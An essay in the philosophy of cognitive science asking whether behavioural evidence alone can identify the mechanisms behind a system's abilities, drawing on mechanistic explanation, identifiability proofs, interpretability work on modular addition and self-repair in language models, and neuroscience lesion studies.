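Cummins thought that functional analysis and describing a mechanism were different kinds of explanation. Piccinini and Craver disagreed in 2011. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a post introducing their paper, Piccinini calls functional analyses "elliptical mechanistic explanations", which describe a mechanism but leave out some of its structure, and become full mechanistic explanations once somebody fills it in. If this is right, psychologists and neuroscientists describe the same mechanisms, and psychology is not autonomous.

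Applied to behavioural evidence, the argument goes as follows:

1. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts that produce a phenomenon, what they do and how they are organised.
2. Behaviour can show which roles something in the system has to fill, but not which parts fill them.
3. An account based on behaviour alone is therefore at most a sketch of a mechanism.

The conclusion says "at most" because many behavioural accounts only report a regularity, without proposing any roles. It also doesn't imply that a sketch explains nothing. Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, finds three claims in Piccinini and Craver's work: that functional and mechanistic explanations are the same kind of explanation, that functional analysis is a type of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory sketches. Someone could accept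 the first two claims and still think that a sketch is sometimes enough.

### What counts as a part

Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as a part. The philosopher Stuart Glennan argues that a psychological model describes a mechanism if it lists components and their causal interactions, even if each component is spread across the brain. Weiskopf replies that "mechanism" then loses most of its meaning, because mechanisms work through the arrangement of their parts in space. For example, a heart can't beat unless its valves and chambers are in the right places.

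Language models make this less of a problem. The pattern that carries the starting month in Llama is spread over many units, but a researcher can specify it exactly, move it to another question and get the predicted answer. Craver's conditions for a real part are that it should have stable properties, be detectable by several independent methods, be open to experimental manipulation and be present in normal working. The pattern comes close to meeting these conditions, none of which requires a part to be a single neuron or a compact cluster.

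Weiskopf points out that a psychological capacity such as attention also meets Craver's conditions. Experimenters can detect attention through people's errors and judgements of similarity, and can manipulate it with rewards and distractions. Because all this evidence is behavioural, attention looks like a counterexample to the second premise, but the experiments show only that people have the capacity, not whether one thing in the brain provides it or many. Weiskopf accepts this, and takes the example to show that the conditions are standards for good explanations in general, which a model can meet without describing a mechanism.

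Behaviour can also favour one algorithm over another. Zednik, in *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes a study of how people sort things into categories, in which Adam Sanborn and colleagues compared three algorithms for the same kind of statistical inference. Only one reproduced the way people's judgements depend on the order in which they see the examples. But Zednik says that researchers who choose an algorithm this way often have to guess which brain structures carry it out. In a similar study of ambiguous pictures, Robin Cao and colleagues picked one of four random processes because it matched how often people's perception flips, then suggested a type of neural network that might implement it. So behaviour can support claims about the algorithm, but the second premise is right about the parts that carry it out.

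### Functional models without a mapping

Weiskopf agrees that many psychological models aren't mechanistic, but denies that this makes them defective. One of his examples is ALCOVE, John Kruschke's 1992 model of categorisation. It stores every example it has met and compares each new item with them. The similarity of two items falls with the distance between them, where distance measures how much they differ in size, colour and so on. A common rule, with invented numbers, shows how this works:

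similarity = e^(−distance)

Suppose a new animal is at distance 1 from the only stored cat and 3 from the only stored dog. The similarities are 0.37 and 0.05, so the probability that the person calls it a cat is 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.05), or about 88%. If the animals differ only in size and the person's attention to size doubles, the distances double to 2 and 6, and the probability rises to about 98%.

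Researchers can therefore use the model to answer a "what if" question about changing a person's attention without mentioning any part of the brain. They can also test it against rivals. ALCOVE stores only individual examples, while a model called SUSTAIN can also store averages, and the evidence in that dispute is mostly behavioural. Weiskopf uses this to answer the objection that, without neural constraint, modellers could propose anything.

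Craver says that without identifying a system's real components, nobody can distinguish how it possibly works from how it actually works. Weiskopf replies that researchers can test whether people have the proposed abilities. If someone explains children's long division as a combination of multiplying and subtracting, a child who can divide but not multiply must be doing it another way. This is a good reply, but such a test establishes which abilities the child uses, which is still a claim about roles.

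Other models contain elements that their makers know to be false. In 1992 John Hummel and Irving Biederman built a network called JIM that recognises objects from simple shapes such as blocks and cones. Like people, it copes well when an object changes size or position, but does worse when a picture is rotated. Its units fire in step when they represent features of the same shape, and out of step when they represent different shapes within the object. To keep the right units in step, Hummel and Biederman gave them links that carry signals infinitely fast, which no brain has. Weiskopf thinks the model loses nothing of interest as a result, because distant groups of neurons do synchronise somehow.

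The mechanists have a strong answer. Synchrony explains how JIM keeps track of which features belong to which shape, and the infinitely fast links only stand in for whatever produces that synchrony. Because of those links, JIM would give the wrong prediction about what happens when signals between two brain areas slow down. JIM may still be a useful explanation of object recognition, but its account of how the synchrony is produced is a sketch.

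### Explaining why, and explaining success

Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that computational neuroscientists often want to know why a neuron responds as it does, and that a mechanism does not tell them. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel found respond to a bar of light at a preferred angle, but respond less when a second bar crosses it. This is puzzling because the second bar shouldn't change the excitation that the cell gets from the earlier stage of the visual pathway. David Heeger's 1992 model explains it by dividing each cell's activity by that of its neighbours. In simplified form,

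response = cell's own drive ÷ (constant + total drive of the local group)

Say the constant is 10 and the cell's drive is 40. If the preferred bar alone gives the group a total of 50, the response is 40 ÷ (10 + 50), or 0.67. If adding the second bar raises the total to 90, the response falls to 40 ÷ (10 + 90), or 0.4, although the cell's own drive hasn't changed.

Neuroscientists have found the same calculation in other circuits, where different biological mechanisms may perform it. Chirimuuta thinks such models can explain by appealing to efficient coding, the idea that neurons should convey information economically. Knowing exactly how the cells divide would not tell us what the division is for. David Kaplan, in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, takes the opposite view, that computational models explain to the extent that they describe the mechanisms responsible.

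Chirimuuta is right that there are two things to explain, and that an answer to one should not be judged as an attempt to answer the other. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues explained GPT-4's errors on ciphers by how it was trained. Adding more facts about the training text would not turn this into an account of how GPT-4 decodes a message.

Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, defends explanations that specify the mathematical function a system computes and why computing it amounts to having some ability in the system's normal environment. One example is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's account of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If your hand is 10 cm to the right of your body's midline and 20 cm in front of you, and a cup is 35 cm to the right and 30 cm in front, the difference is 25 cm to the right and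 10 cm forward. Moving your hand by that amount takes it to the cup.

This explains why the movement succeeds, however neurons represent the positions. But any other way of getting the same difference would work equally well, so this can't explain how the brain gets it. Likewise, "It computes exclusive-or" is true of both toy networks but doesn't explain why damage affects them differently.

Two later papers question whether functional analysis is always trying to describe a mechanism. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver support their main premise with claims about what functional analyses should be. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees with Piccinini and Craver that leaving out structure is not enough to make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation. But Rumana adds that functional analysis also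 involves the structure of a task, and would be distinct if tasks don't depend on mechanisms. For example, six months after August is February because there are 12 months in a year. This is a fact about the calendar, not the inside of Llama, and it helps explain why a system that answers correctly has to do something equivalent to subtracting 12 from 14.

These critics show that an account can be worth having without identifying a mechanism's parts, but not that behaviour can identify those parts. In his later work, Piccinini sounds much less willing to accept that such accounts can be worth having. Downes, a writer on education who agrees with Piccinini, quotes him as saying that a good explanation of a cognitive phenomenon "should identify neural components". Downes also quotes a reviewer who complains that Piccinini denigrates "vast amounts of cognitive science".

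### Mechanisms at several levels

The argument would be much less plausible if a mechanistic explanation had to cover every neuron. Machamer and colleagues say that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. The opening of a sodium channel is part of how a neuron's voltage rises, which is part of how one neuron signals to another. Scientists stop at whatever level their field treats as unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, rarely go on to the quantum mechanics of a chemical bond.

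Machamer and colleagues also distinguish a sketch from a schema, which is an abstract description that someone can fill in with known parts. "DNA makes RNA, and RNA makes protein" is a schema because biologists know the steps it leaves out. A sketch can be just as brief, but its gaps matter because nobody knows the missing steps.

Researchers can describe Llama's addition at several levels. They can say that it adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 to February, that groups of neurons in layer 18 represent the sum as positions in repeating cycles, or that 28 particular neurons have particular weights. The first description is as mechanistic as the others if something in Llama represents the total and something downstream converts it to a month. Without evidence for those components, the description is only a sketch of a possible mechanism.

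Williams and colleagues argue that no level is uniquely mechanistic, and that lower levels are not more real than higher ones. They criticise researchers who search for the one true way to divide up a network. When researchers train a replacement model made of features, the settings they choose affect whether they get a few broad features or many narrow ones. Williams and colleagues think neither set has to be wrong, because different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's answers or detecting deception. Not every division is acceptable, though, since the terms "OR" and "AND" still match nothing in network B.

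How much detail to include is a separate dispute. According to *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Kaplan and Craver think a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel, who also defend mechanistic explanation, argue that extra biophysical detail often adds nothing. They are surely right about Llama's addition, because most of the other neurons in layer 18 do little for this task.

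The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes what remains of the mechanistic ideal as explaining things by their causes and by "the organized capacities of their component parts". It notes that cognitive scientists often call something a mechanism when they have only listed the computational tasks between a stimulus and a response. By Piccinini and Craver's standard, such a list is a sketch of a mechanism.

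### "It answers by matching surface patterns"

People often say that a language model answers by matching surface patterns. Suppose someone asks a model whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of steel is heavier, and it correctly says that they weigh the same. They then change the steel to two kilograms, and the model still says that the weights are equal. If we say that the model matched a surface pattern, what kind of explanation have we given?

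An account drawn from behaviour may be only a description. If "matching surface patterns" means that the model answers "the same" whenever a question resembles the old riddle, whatever the numbers are, then the claim summarises the model's answers and predicts new ones. An experimenter can check it by varying the wording and the weights in the question. But "matching" is what Craver calls a filler term, like "processing" or "controlling", because it names an activity without specifying what performs it or how.

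An account drawn from behaviour becomes a sketch of a mechanism when it assigns roles to components. For example, one component might recognise the wording of the riddle and another might supply its usual answer, which then overrides the result of comparing the weights. If so, the model should make fewer mistakes when the question is about wool and bricks and the weights are unchanged. But a rival sketch, on which the model never compares the weights, could predict the same answers. The two sketches differ over whether the model computes that two kilograms is more than one but fails to use the result, much as Llama often had the right total but gave the wrong month.

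For a full mechanistic explanation, a researcher would have to find the components that respond to the riddle's wording and trace how they raise the probability of "the same". Copying their activations into the question about wool and bricks should make the model answer "the same" there too. If the model has compared the weights, disabling the components should make it answer "steel" to the altered riddle. The researcher would also need to show what happens to the information about the weights, and repeat the tests on questions not used to find the components. The explanation would not need to list every neuron. If disabling those components left the mistake in place, and no other components did the same job, the sketch would be wrong even if it had correctly predicted every answer.

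## How far behaviour leaves the mechanism open

Two explanations of how a model answers the feathers riddle can predict the same answers to every question tried so far and different answers to the next one. An experimenter who knows nothing about the machine may never find the difference by asking more questions, because two different mechanisms can give the same answer to every question. But if she knows the network's general design and can measure its outputs exactly, she can sometimes use them to work out almost every weight.

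### Machines that no experiment can tell apart

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied machines that an experimenter can't open. The experimenter can only choose the inputs and watch the outputs. Each machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to its next state, and the output depends on the state.

A box has a button and a lamp that is on after an odd number of presses. The simplest such box has two states. Another has four states, counts the presses up to four before starting again, and turns the lamp on at one and three. It keeps track of more than the first box, but no sequence of presses can distinguish them.

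Moore also proved that, whatever experiment someone performs, some other machine would have given the same results and then behaved differently later. A third box might work normally for a million presses and then stay dark, and someone who stopped at a thousand would never find out. But if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment can settle how it will behave from then on. Even then, the experiment identifies only the simplest machine with this behaviour, so the box that counts to four remains a possibility.

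Real experiments are also noisy. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. They imagine every mechanism that would make the claim false and find the one that is hardest to distinguish from the real mechanism with the experiments allowed. The information distance, *D*\*, is the average evidence against that rival from each trial, when the experimenter divides the trials among the experiments in the best way. They measure evidence as the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the result is under the real mechanism than under the rival. Then

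average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ *D*\*

where α is the highest acceptable chance of asserting the claim if it is false.

Suppose someone wants to show that a coin favours heads, and it lands heads 90% of the time. The hardest alternative to rule out is a fair coin, and each toss provides 0.37 units of evidence against it on average. If α is 0.05, she needs ln(1/α), or about 3 units in total, which takes at least eight tosses on average. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, each toss provides only 0.02 units, and she needs about 150 tosses.

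If the distance is zero, either a rival mechanism produces the same data as the real one, or there are rivals whose data come as close to it as you like. A procedure that limits false claims to 5% could then assert the true claim at most 5% of the time, however many trials were run.

He and colleagues built two networks to show that this can happen. Both consist of noisy units that are either on or off. The first is recurrent, so signals can travel in loops. Each of its four units takes input from the other three and should come on if an odd number of them are on, which it gets right between 78% and 85% of the time. The second is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output two steps later.

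In the chain, the output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong:

0.697² + 0.303² = 0.578

In the recurrent network, the input reaches the output through all three of the other units. The effects of those units' starting values cancel out, and the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, as it does in the chain. The information distance between the two networks is therefore zero for anyone who only sets this input and reads this output. The networks still differ in integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness of how much a system depends on its parts working together, which is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Recording a single unit inside the network distinguishes the two with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials.

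The two networks in this example behave differently after one step or three, so the experimenter could have told them apart by reading the output at a different time. He and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network has a loop-free twin that matches it at any one chosen delay. The twin adds a fresh copy of all the units for each step, so a four-unit network run for two steps needs a twin with 12 units. Their theorem shows that a fixed set of behavioural tests can fail to settle a claim, though another behavioural test may settle it.

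### Working back from outputs to weights

Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that for networks with a certain smooth activation function, the outputs for all possible inputs determine the weights, apart from changes that leave the outputs the same, such as renumbering the hidden units. The result excludes some exceptional networks. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for networks of rectified units, which output their net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and turned it into a working procedure for recovering the weights from the outputs.

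Take a network with one input, *x*, and one rectified unit:

output = 3 × max(0, 2*x* − 4)

The output stays at 0 until *x* reaches 2 and then rises by 6 for every increase of 1 in *x*. Someone who didn't know the formula could find the bend at 2 and measure the slope of 6. But suppose we multiply the numbers inside the brackets by 5 and divide the output weight by 5:

output = 0.6 × max(0, 10*x* − 20)

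The bend is still at 2 and the slope is still 6. When *x* is 3, the first formula gives 3 × 2 and the second gives 0.6 × 10, which are both 6. In general, for any positive number *c*,

*v* × max(0, *wx* + *b*) = (*v*/*c*) × max(0, *cwx* + *cb*)

Experiments on the outputs cannot determine which value of *c* the network uses. The value doesn't matter much for explaining the network, because the unit switches on for the same inputs and makes the same contribution to the output whatever *c* is.

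With two inputs, the bends form lines across the plane of possible inputs. A unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. The line for a unit in the second layer changes direction where it crosses a first-layer unit's line, because the first-layer unit feeds into it and switches on or off there. An experimenter can therefore tell which layer a unit is in from whether its line changes direction, and can calculate the weight between the two units from the size of the change. Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers very accurately, including networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They also recovered most of the second layer in small two-layer networks.

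To recover a network's weights by this method, the experimenter has to know that the network consists of fully connected layers of rectified units, though not how many units there are. She also has to be able to enter any numbers she likes and measure the outputs exactly, so the network's owner could defeat the method by adding noise to the outputs. Even without noise, some weights can't be recovered. If one unit is always off when the next is on, slightly changing the weight between them doesn't change the network's outputs.

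These conditions explain why Rolnick and Körding's result doesn't contradict He and colleagues' theorem. The chain and the recurrent network have different designs, and the experimenter could read them only once, after two steps. Rolnick and Körding rule out other designs at the start and allow unlimited measurements. Their proof doesn't cover language models, which take in tokens rather than arbitrary numbers, contain parts other than rectified units, and in many cases return only words.

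Even if someone could recover all of a language model's weights from its behaviour, they would only have the kind of internal evidence that anyone can already download for Llama. They would still have to explain what the network computes with those weights.

### Adding on a circle

Researchers have disputed how equally accurate networks do modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a clock the fixed number is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had learned to do modular addition. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that they trained it on only 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and that it eventually got the other 70% right.

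According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network doesn't store angles directly, but it can calculate the position of the sum from the positions of the two numbers:

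cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

It then gives each possible answer, at angle *C*, a score of cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. This procedure is now known as the clock.

The clock has to multiply a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the part that moves information between tokens. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it couldn't multiply in this way. Both learned to add numbers modulo 59, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that only the standard one used the clock. They called the other procedure the pizza. It finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle:

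(cos *A* + cos *B*) ÷ 2 = cos((*A* − *B*)/2) × cos((*A* + *B*)/2)

(sin *A* + sin *B*) ÷ 2 = cos((*A* − *B*)/2) × sin((*A* + *B*)/2)

All the pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which thin slice of the circle the midpoint is in. This needs only averages and absolute values, which rectified units can calculate easily. The score for a possible answer is

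|cos((*A* − *B*)/2)| × cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)

The first factor makes the score depend on how far apart the two numbers are. The table lists the right answer's score for some sums on a 12-hour clock.

| Sum | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 + 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is at the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, so the pizza method can't distinguish the two sums. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, but with three it was 91.4%.

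### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem gives the conditions under which a number's remainders are enough to identify it. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10.

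The networks use a less exact method, in which each neuron responds when the answer is in a set of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. Many numbers fit the neurons of one circle, but usually only the right answer fits the neurons of every circle. The number of circles needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number that the network divides by. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and ordinary layered networks without attention. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search in the same order but store their lists differently.

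In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that Zhong and colleagues' networks all use the same procedure. They downloaded one original clock network and one original pizza network, and examined together all the neurons that used the same circle. In both networks, the neurons' net inputs formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza requires, and this disc accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Neurons in both also responded most strongly to numbers that were close together on the circle, supposedly a mark of the pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

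Networks that received the two numbers side by side and had no attention showed a different arrangement. They kept the two positions separate, so their activity formed the surface of a ring doughnut rather than a disc.

The remainder account is a serious challenge to the 2023 account because it was tested on the original networks, but not all later papers have adopted it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still cites the clock and the pizza as evidence that one task can have several algorithms, though it credits the remainder account with unifying them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, published in October 2026, still uses the clock as the standard explanation. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), three transformers trained from different random starting weights all developed a mechanism based on rotation, though such networks can differ in which circles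 they use and how many.

Whether these networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. They all place numbers on circles and combine the results, but someone who wanted to disable the right neurons would need to know which circles a particular network uses, and couldn't learn this from its accuracy. Accuracy also wouldn't have revealed the disc in the clock network, which researchers overlooked for two years even though they had all the weights.

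### How much equally good networks vary

He and colleagues measured this variation in 30 small recurrent networks. Each had six hidden units and learned to read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 were right every time. In each network, the researchers tried interchange interventions on every set of hidden units and found the smallest set with a success rate above 90%. That set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

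They did the same with six versions of GPT-2, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. One was OpenAI's original. The other five had the same design and differed from one another only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. All six picked the right name at least 98.9% of the time. Swapping two of the 144 attention heads was enough in each of the five seed models, but three had to be swapped in the original.

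The seed models are more alike than this might suggest. If the required success rate is 95% instead of 90%, three of them still need two heads and the other two need three. But the best pairs succeed between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, so the difference in size depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose. Four of the five models also use one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, while the fifth uses layers 8 and 9. The original model, which OpenAI trained on a different collection of text, is less like them, and its best pair succeeds only 47% of the time.

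One of the seed models also changed during training. Over the second half, the number of heads it needed for a 95% success rate went from two to three and back to two. Its accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2% during this period, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

Neuroscientists have found a similar problem in living circuits. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder published a study of a circuit in which groups of neurons fire in a fixed order to produce one of the rhythms in a lobster's stomach. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the neurons. About 450,000 versions produced a rhythm like those recorded from real lobsters. Some of these versions had very different settings but produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

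All the versions had the same basic wiring, so anyone who only wants to know which neurons inhibit which could say that they share a mechanism. They differ in how much each connection contributes, and therefore perhaps in what would happen if a drug blocked one of them. This is a reason to measure the strengths directly and in the same animal, because a circuit modelled with one synapse's strength from one lobster and another's from a second might not work. The study concerns the physiology of a nervous system, so it doesn't show how much language models vary.

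*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares artificial networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the ordinary way to reproduce those pictures. The pictures looked almost identical, but the networks were organised very differently. In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained version, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that had little to do with its parts.

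Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training tends to split up information that belongs together and mix it with information that should be separate. Their evidence comes from a few networks that draw pictures, so it can't establish whether this is true of language models. But it does show that networks with nearly the same outputs can differ a great deal inside. Rolnick and Körding's result assumes exact knowledge of the outputs, so it is no guarantee in practice.

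### What finer behavioural evidence can separate

An experimenter who can't look inside a network can still tell some mechanisms apart by testing it on new inputs. Suppose two networks are trained to add modulo 59. One memorises its training sums, and the other places numbers on circles. Both get all the training sums right. On new sums, the first can only guess, so it should be right about once in 59 attempts, while the second should nearly always be right.

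Networks trained on modular addition often get the training sums right long before they can do new ones, and then suddenly improve on the new ones. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* reports that the rotation mechanism appears at the time of this improvement. Accuracy on the training sums alone would not reveal its appearance, because the network was already getting them right.

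Errors and scores can provide the kind of behavioural signature that Williams and colleagues recommend looking for. If a network uses the pizza, its mistakes should be more common when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on one of its circles. A fully trained network may make too few mistakes for this to show, but its output scores can still reveal a pattern. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs of numbers that are the same distance apart:

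distance irrelevance = average spread among pairs with the same difference ÷ spread among all pairs

The measure would be 0 if the score depended only on the difference between the numbers, and close to 1 if the difference had almost no effect. Zhong and colleagues got 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one. Anyone who can see the scores can repeat this measurement without access to the weights.

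The low value is good evidence that the first network doesn't use the clock, because the clock gives the right answer the same score however far apart the numbers are. The high value is weaker evidence that the standard network uses the clock. Zhong and colleagues treated a high value as typical of the clock, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found the pizza's disc of midpoints in one of their clock networks.

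## How far internal evidence fixes the mechanism

Zhong and colleagues had every weight of their clock network but still missed the disc of midpoints in it, so complete access doesn't guarantee a correct account of how a network works. Researchers can test what methods for looking inside a network establish by trying them on a machine that engineers already understand.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

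Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other people had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which gave Jonas and Kording the equivalent of a perfect connectome. They ran a simulation of the chip in which they could record every transistor. Their three "behaviours" were starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

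They first used an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. They then made lesions by jamming one transistor at a time in the "on" position, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. About 1,560 transistors were essential to all three games, and about as many were essential to none. Another 200 were essential to two games, and 186 to only one. No transistor is specialised for a game such as Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist with results like these might conclude that one was. Transistors make up simple parts such as adders, and a game may or may not need a given part while it starts up.

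Recordings were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as a neuron's firing rate depends on a stimulus, although they had no direct role in setting that brightness. Most pairs of transistors showed almost no correlation, but treating the transistors as independent would have given badly wrong predictions of how often many of them switched together.

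One statistical method infers which regions of the chip influence others. It correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip was running the game Pitfall. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some of which followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. This identified real signals but didn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

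Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been easier to interpret if they had controlled the code, because they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also think it would have helped to know that processors contain adders, because they could then have searched for one. Their results are evidence against gathering data and hoping that an explanation will emerge, but not against internal evidence in general.

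Jonas and Kording also chose a hard case, because the three games run on the same transistors and differ in their programs, which are stored in memory. Sejnowski and colleagues had given a similar reason for thinking that structure reveals less about a computer than about a brain. A language model is like the processor in that it uses the same weights for whatever task the prompt sets.

### From finding a part to knowing its role

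*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps between observing something inside a network and explaining how the network works. It shows that neuroscientists and people who study artificial networks have run into the same difficulties.

A system can contain information that it doesn't use. In 2018 Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues found that researchers can read a picture's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the picture. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that language-processing networks can encode grammatical or other linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. A probe that reads a property accurately is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information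 and checking whether later steps change as expected. Dalton did this with the carry in Olmo, and the expected change seldom appeared.

Even when a part is known to affect behaviour, its role may be unknown. Some neurons in monkeys and people respond mainly to faces, and stimulating them changes how faces look. This shows that the neurons contribute to seeing faces, but not whether they detect a face, measure its features or pass on a result computed elsewhere.

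The GPT-2 models that He and colleagues studied present the same problem. In one of them, swapping the outputs of two attention heads makes the model choose the other name 96% of the time, while swapping either head's output alone does so at most 42% of the time. The earlier head might find the name for the later one to use, or each might contribute separately to the answer. Swapping only the earlier head's output could distinguish these accounts, since this should change the later head's output if the later head depends on the earlier one.

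### Songbirds that recover

Damage is harder to interpret when the rest of the system reacts to it. Zebra finches learn a song and repeat it with great precision. The song's timing depends on a brain area called HVC, which receives signals from a smaller area called Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues temporarily silenced Nif with a drug, and the birds' songs fell apart and sounded like the babbling of young birds. When the researchers destroyed Nif in other birds, those birds sang almost normally as soon as they started singing again, two days later. The drug's effect therefore doesn't by itself show that Nif helps to produce the song.

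To find out why, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped immediately, and some songs in the next few hours were badly degraded. By the second day, both the songs and the average pattern of activity in HVC had largely recovered. The sudden loss of input had disrupted HVC, which then adjusted. Silencing Nif had therefore made it seem more important to the song than it was.

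Recovery can also mislead in the opposite direction. As *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains, an animal may recover because the damaged area was never directly involved, or because another area has taken over. Otchy and colleagues could argue against relearning because their birds had not practised in the meantime. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes a later experiment that permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were disrupted for one to three months and then became very similar to the originals, but some of the activity in HVC remained abnormal.

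Damaging two brain areas together can reveal effects that damaging only one does not. In monkeys, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, destroying either one causes only a temporary impairment, while destroying both causes a lasting one.

### Self-repair in language models

A language model can compensate for damage even though it has no time to recover. Its weights stay fixed, and it may produce the next token in a fraction of a second. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with damage.

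Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads in several families of models. Each head adds something directly to the score of the correct next token. If nothing compensates, removing the head should lower the score by that amount. They define

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct contribution

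If a head contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many kinds of ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Perhaps 30% of the effect comes from rescaling, without any change in what the remaining parts of the model do. Before calculating its scores, a model divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head tends to reduce that size, which amplifies everything left. If the correct token has a score of 15 and removing the head increases the amplification by 2%, the score rises by 0.3. This offsets more than half the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5.

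Other cases look more like backup. In the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John, three heads contribute heavily to writing the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the intact model scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

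Such backups can be invisible in an undamaged model. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two signals, 5 from a main part and 4 from a backup. A third part also produces a 4 but is connected to nothing. Removing either the backup or the unconnected part leaves the output at 5. Once the main part is removed, the output falls to 4, and removing the backup as well reduces it to 0, while removing the unconnected part still has no effect.

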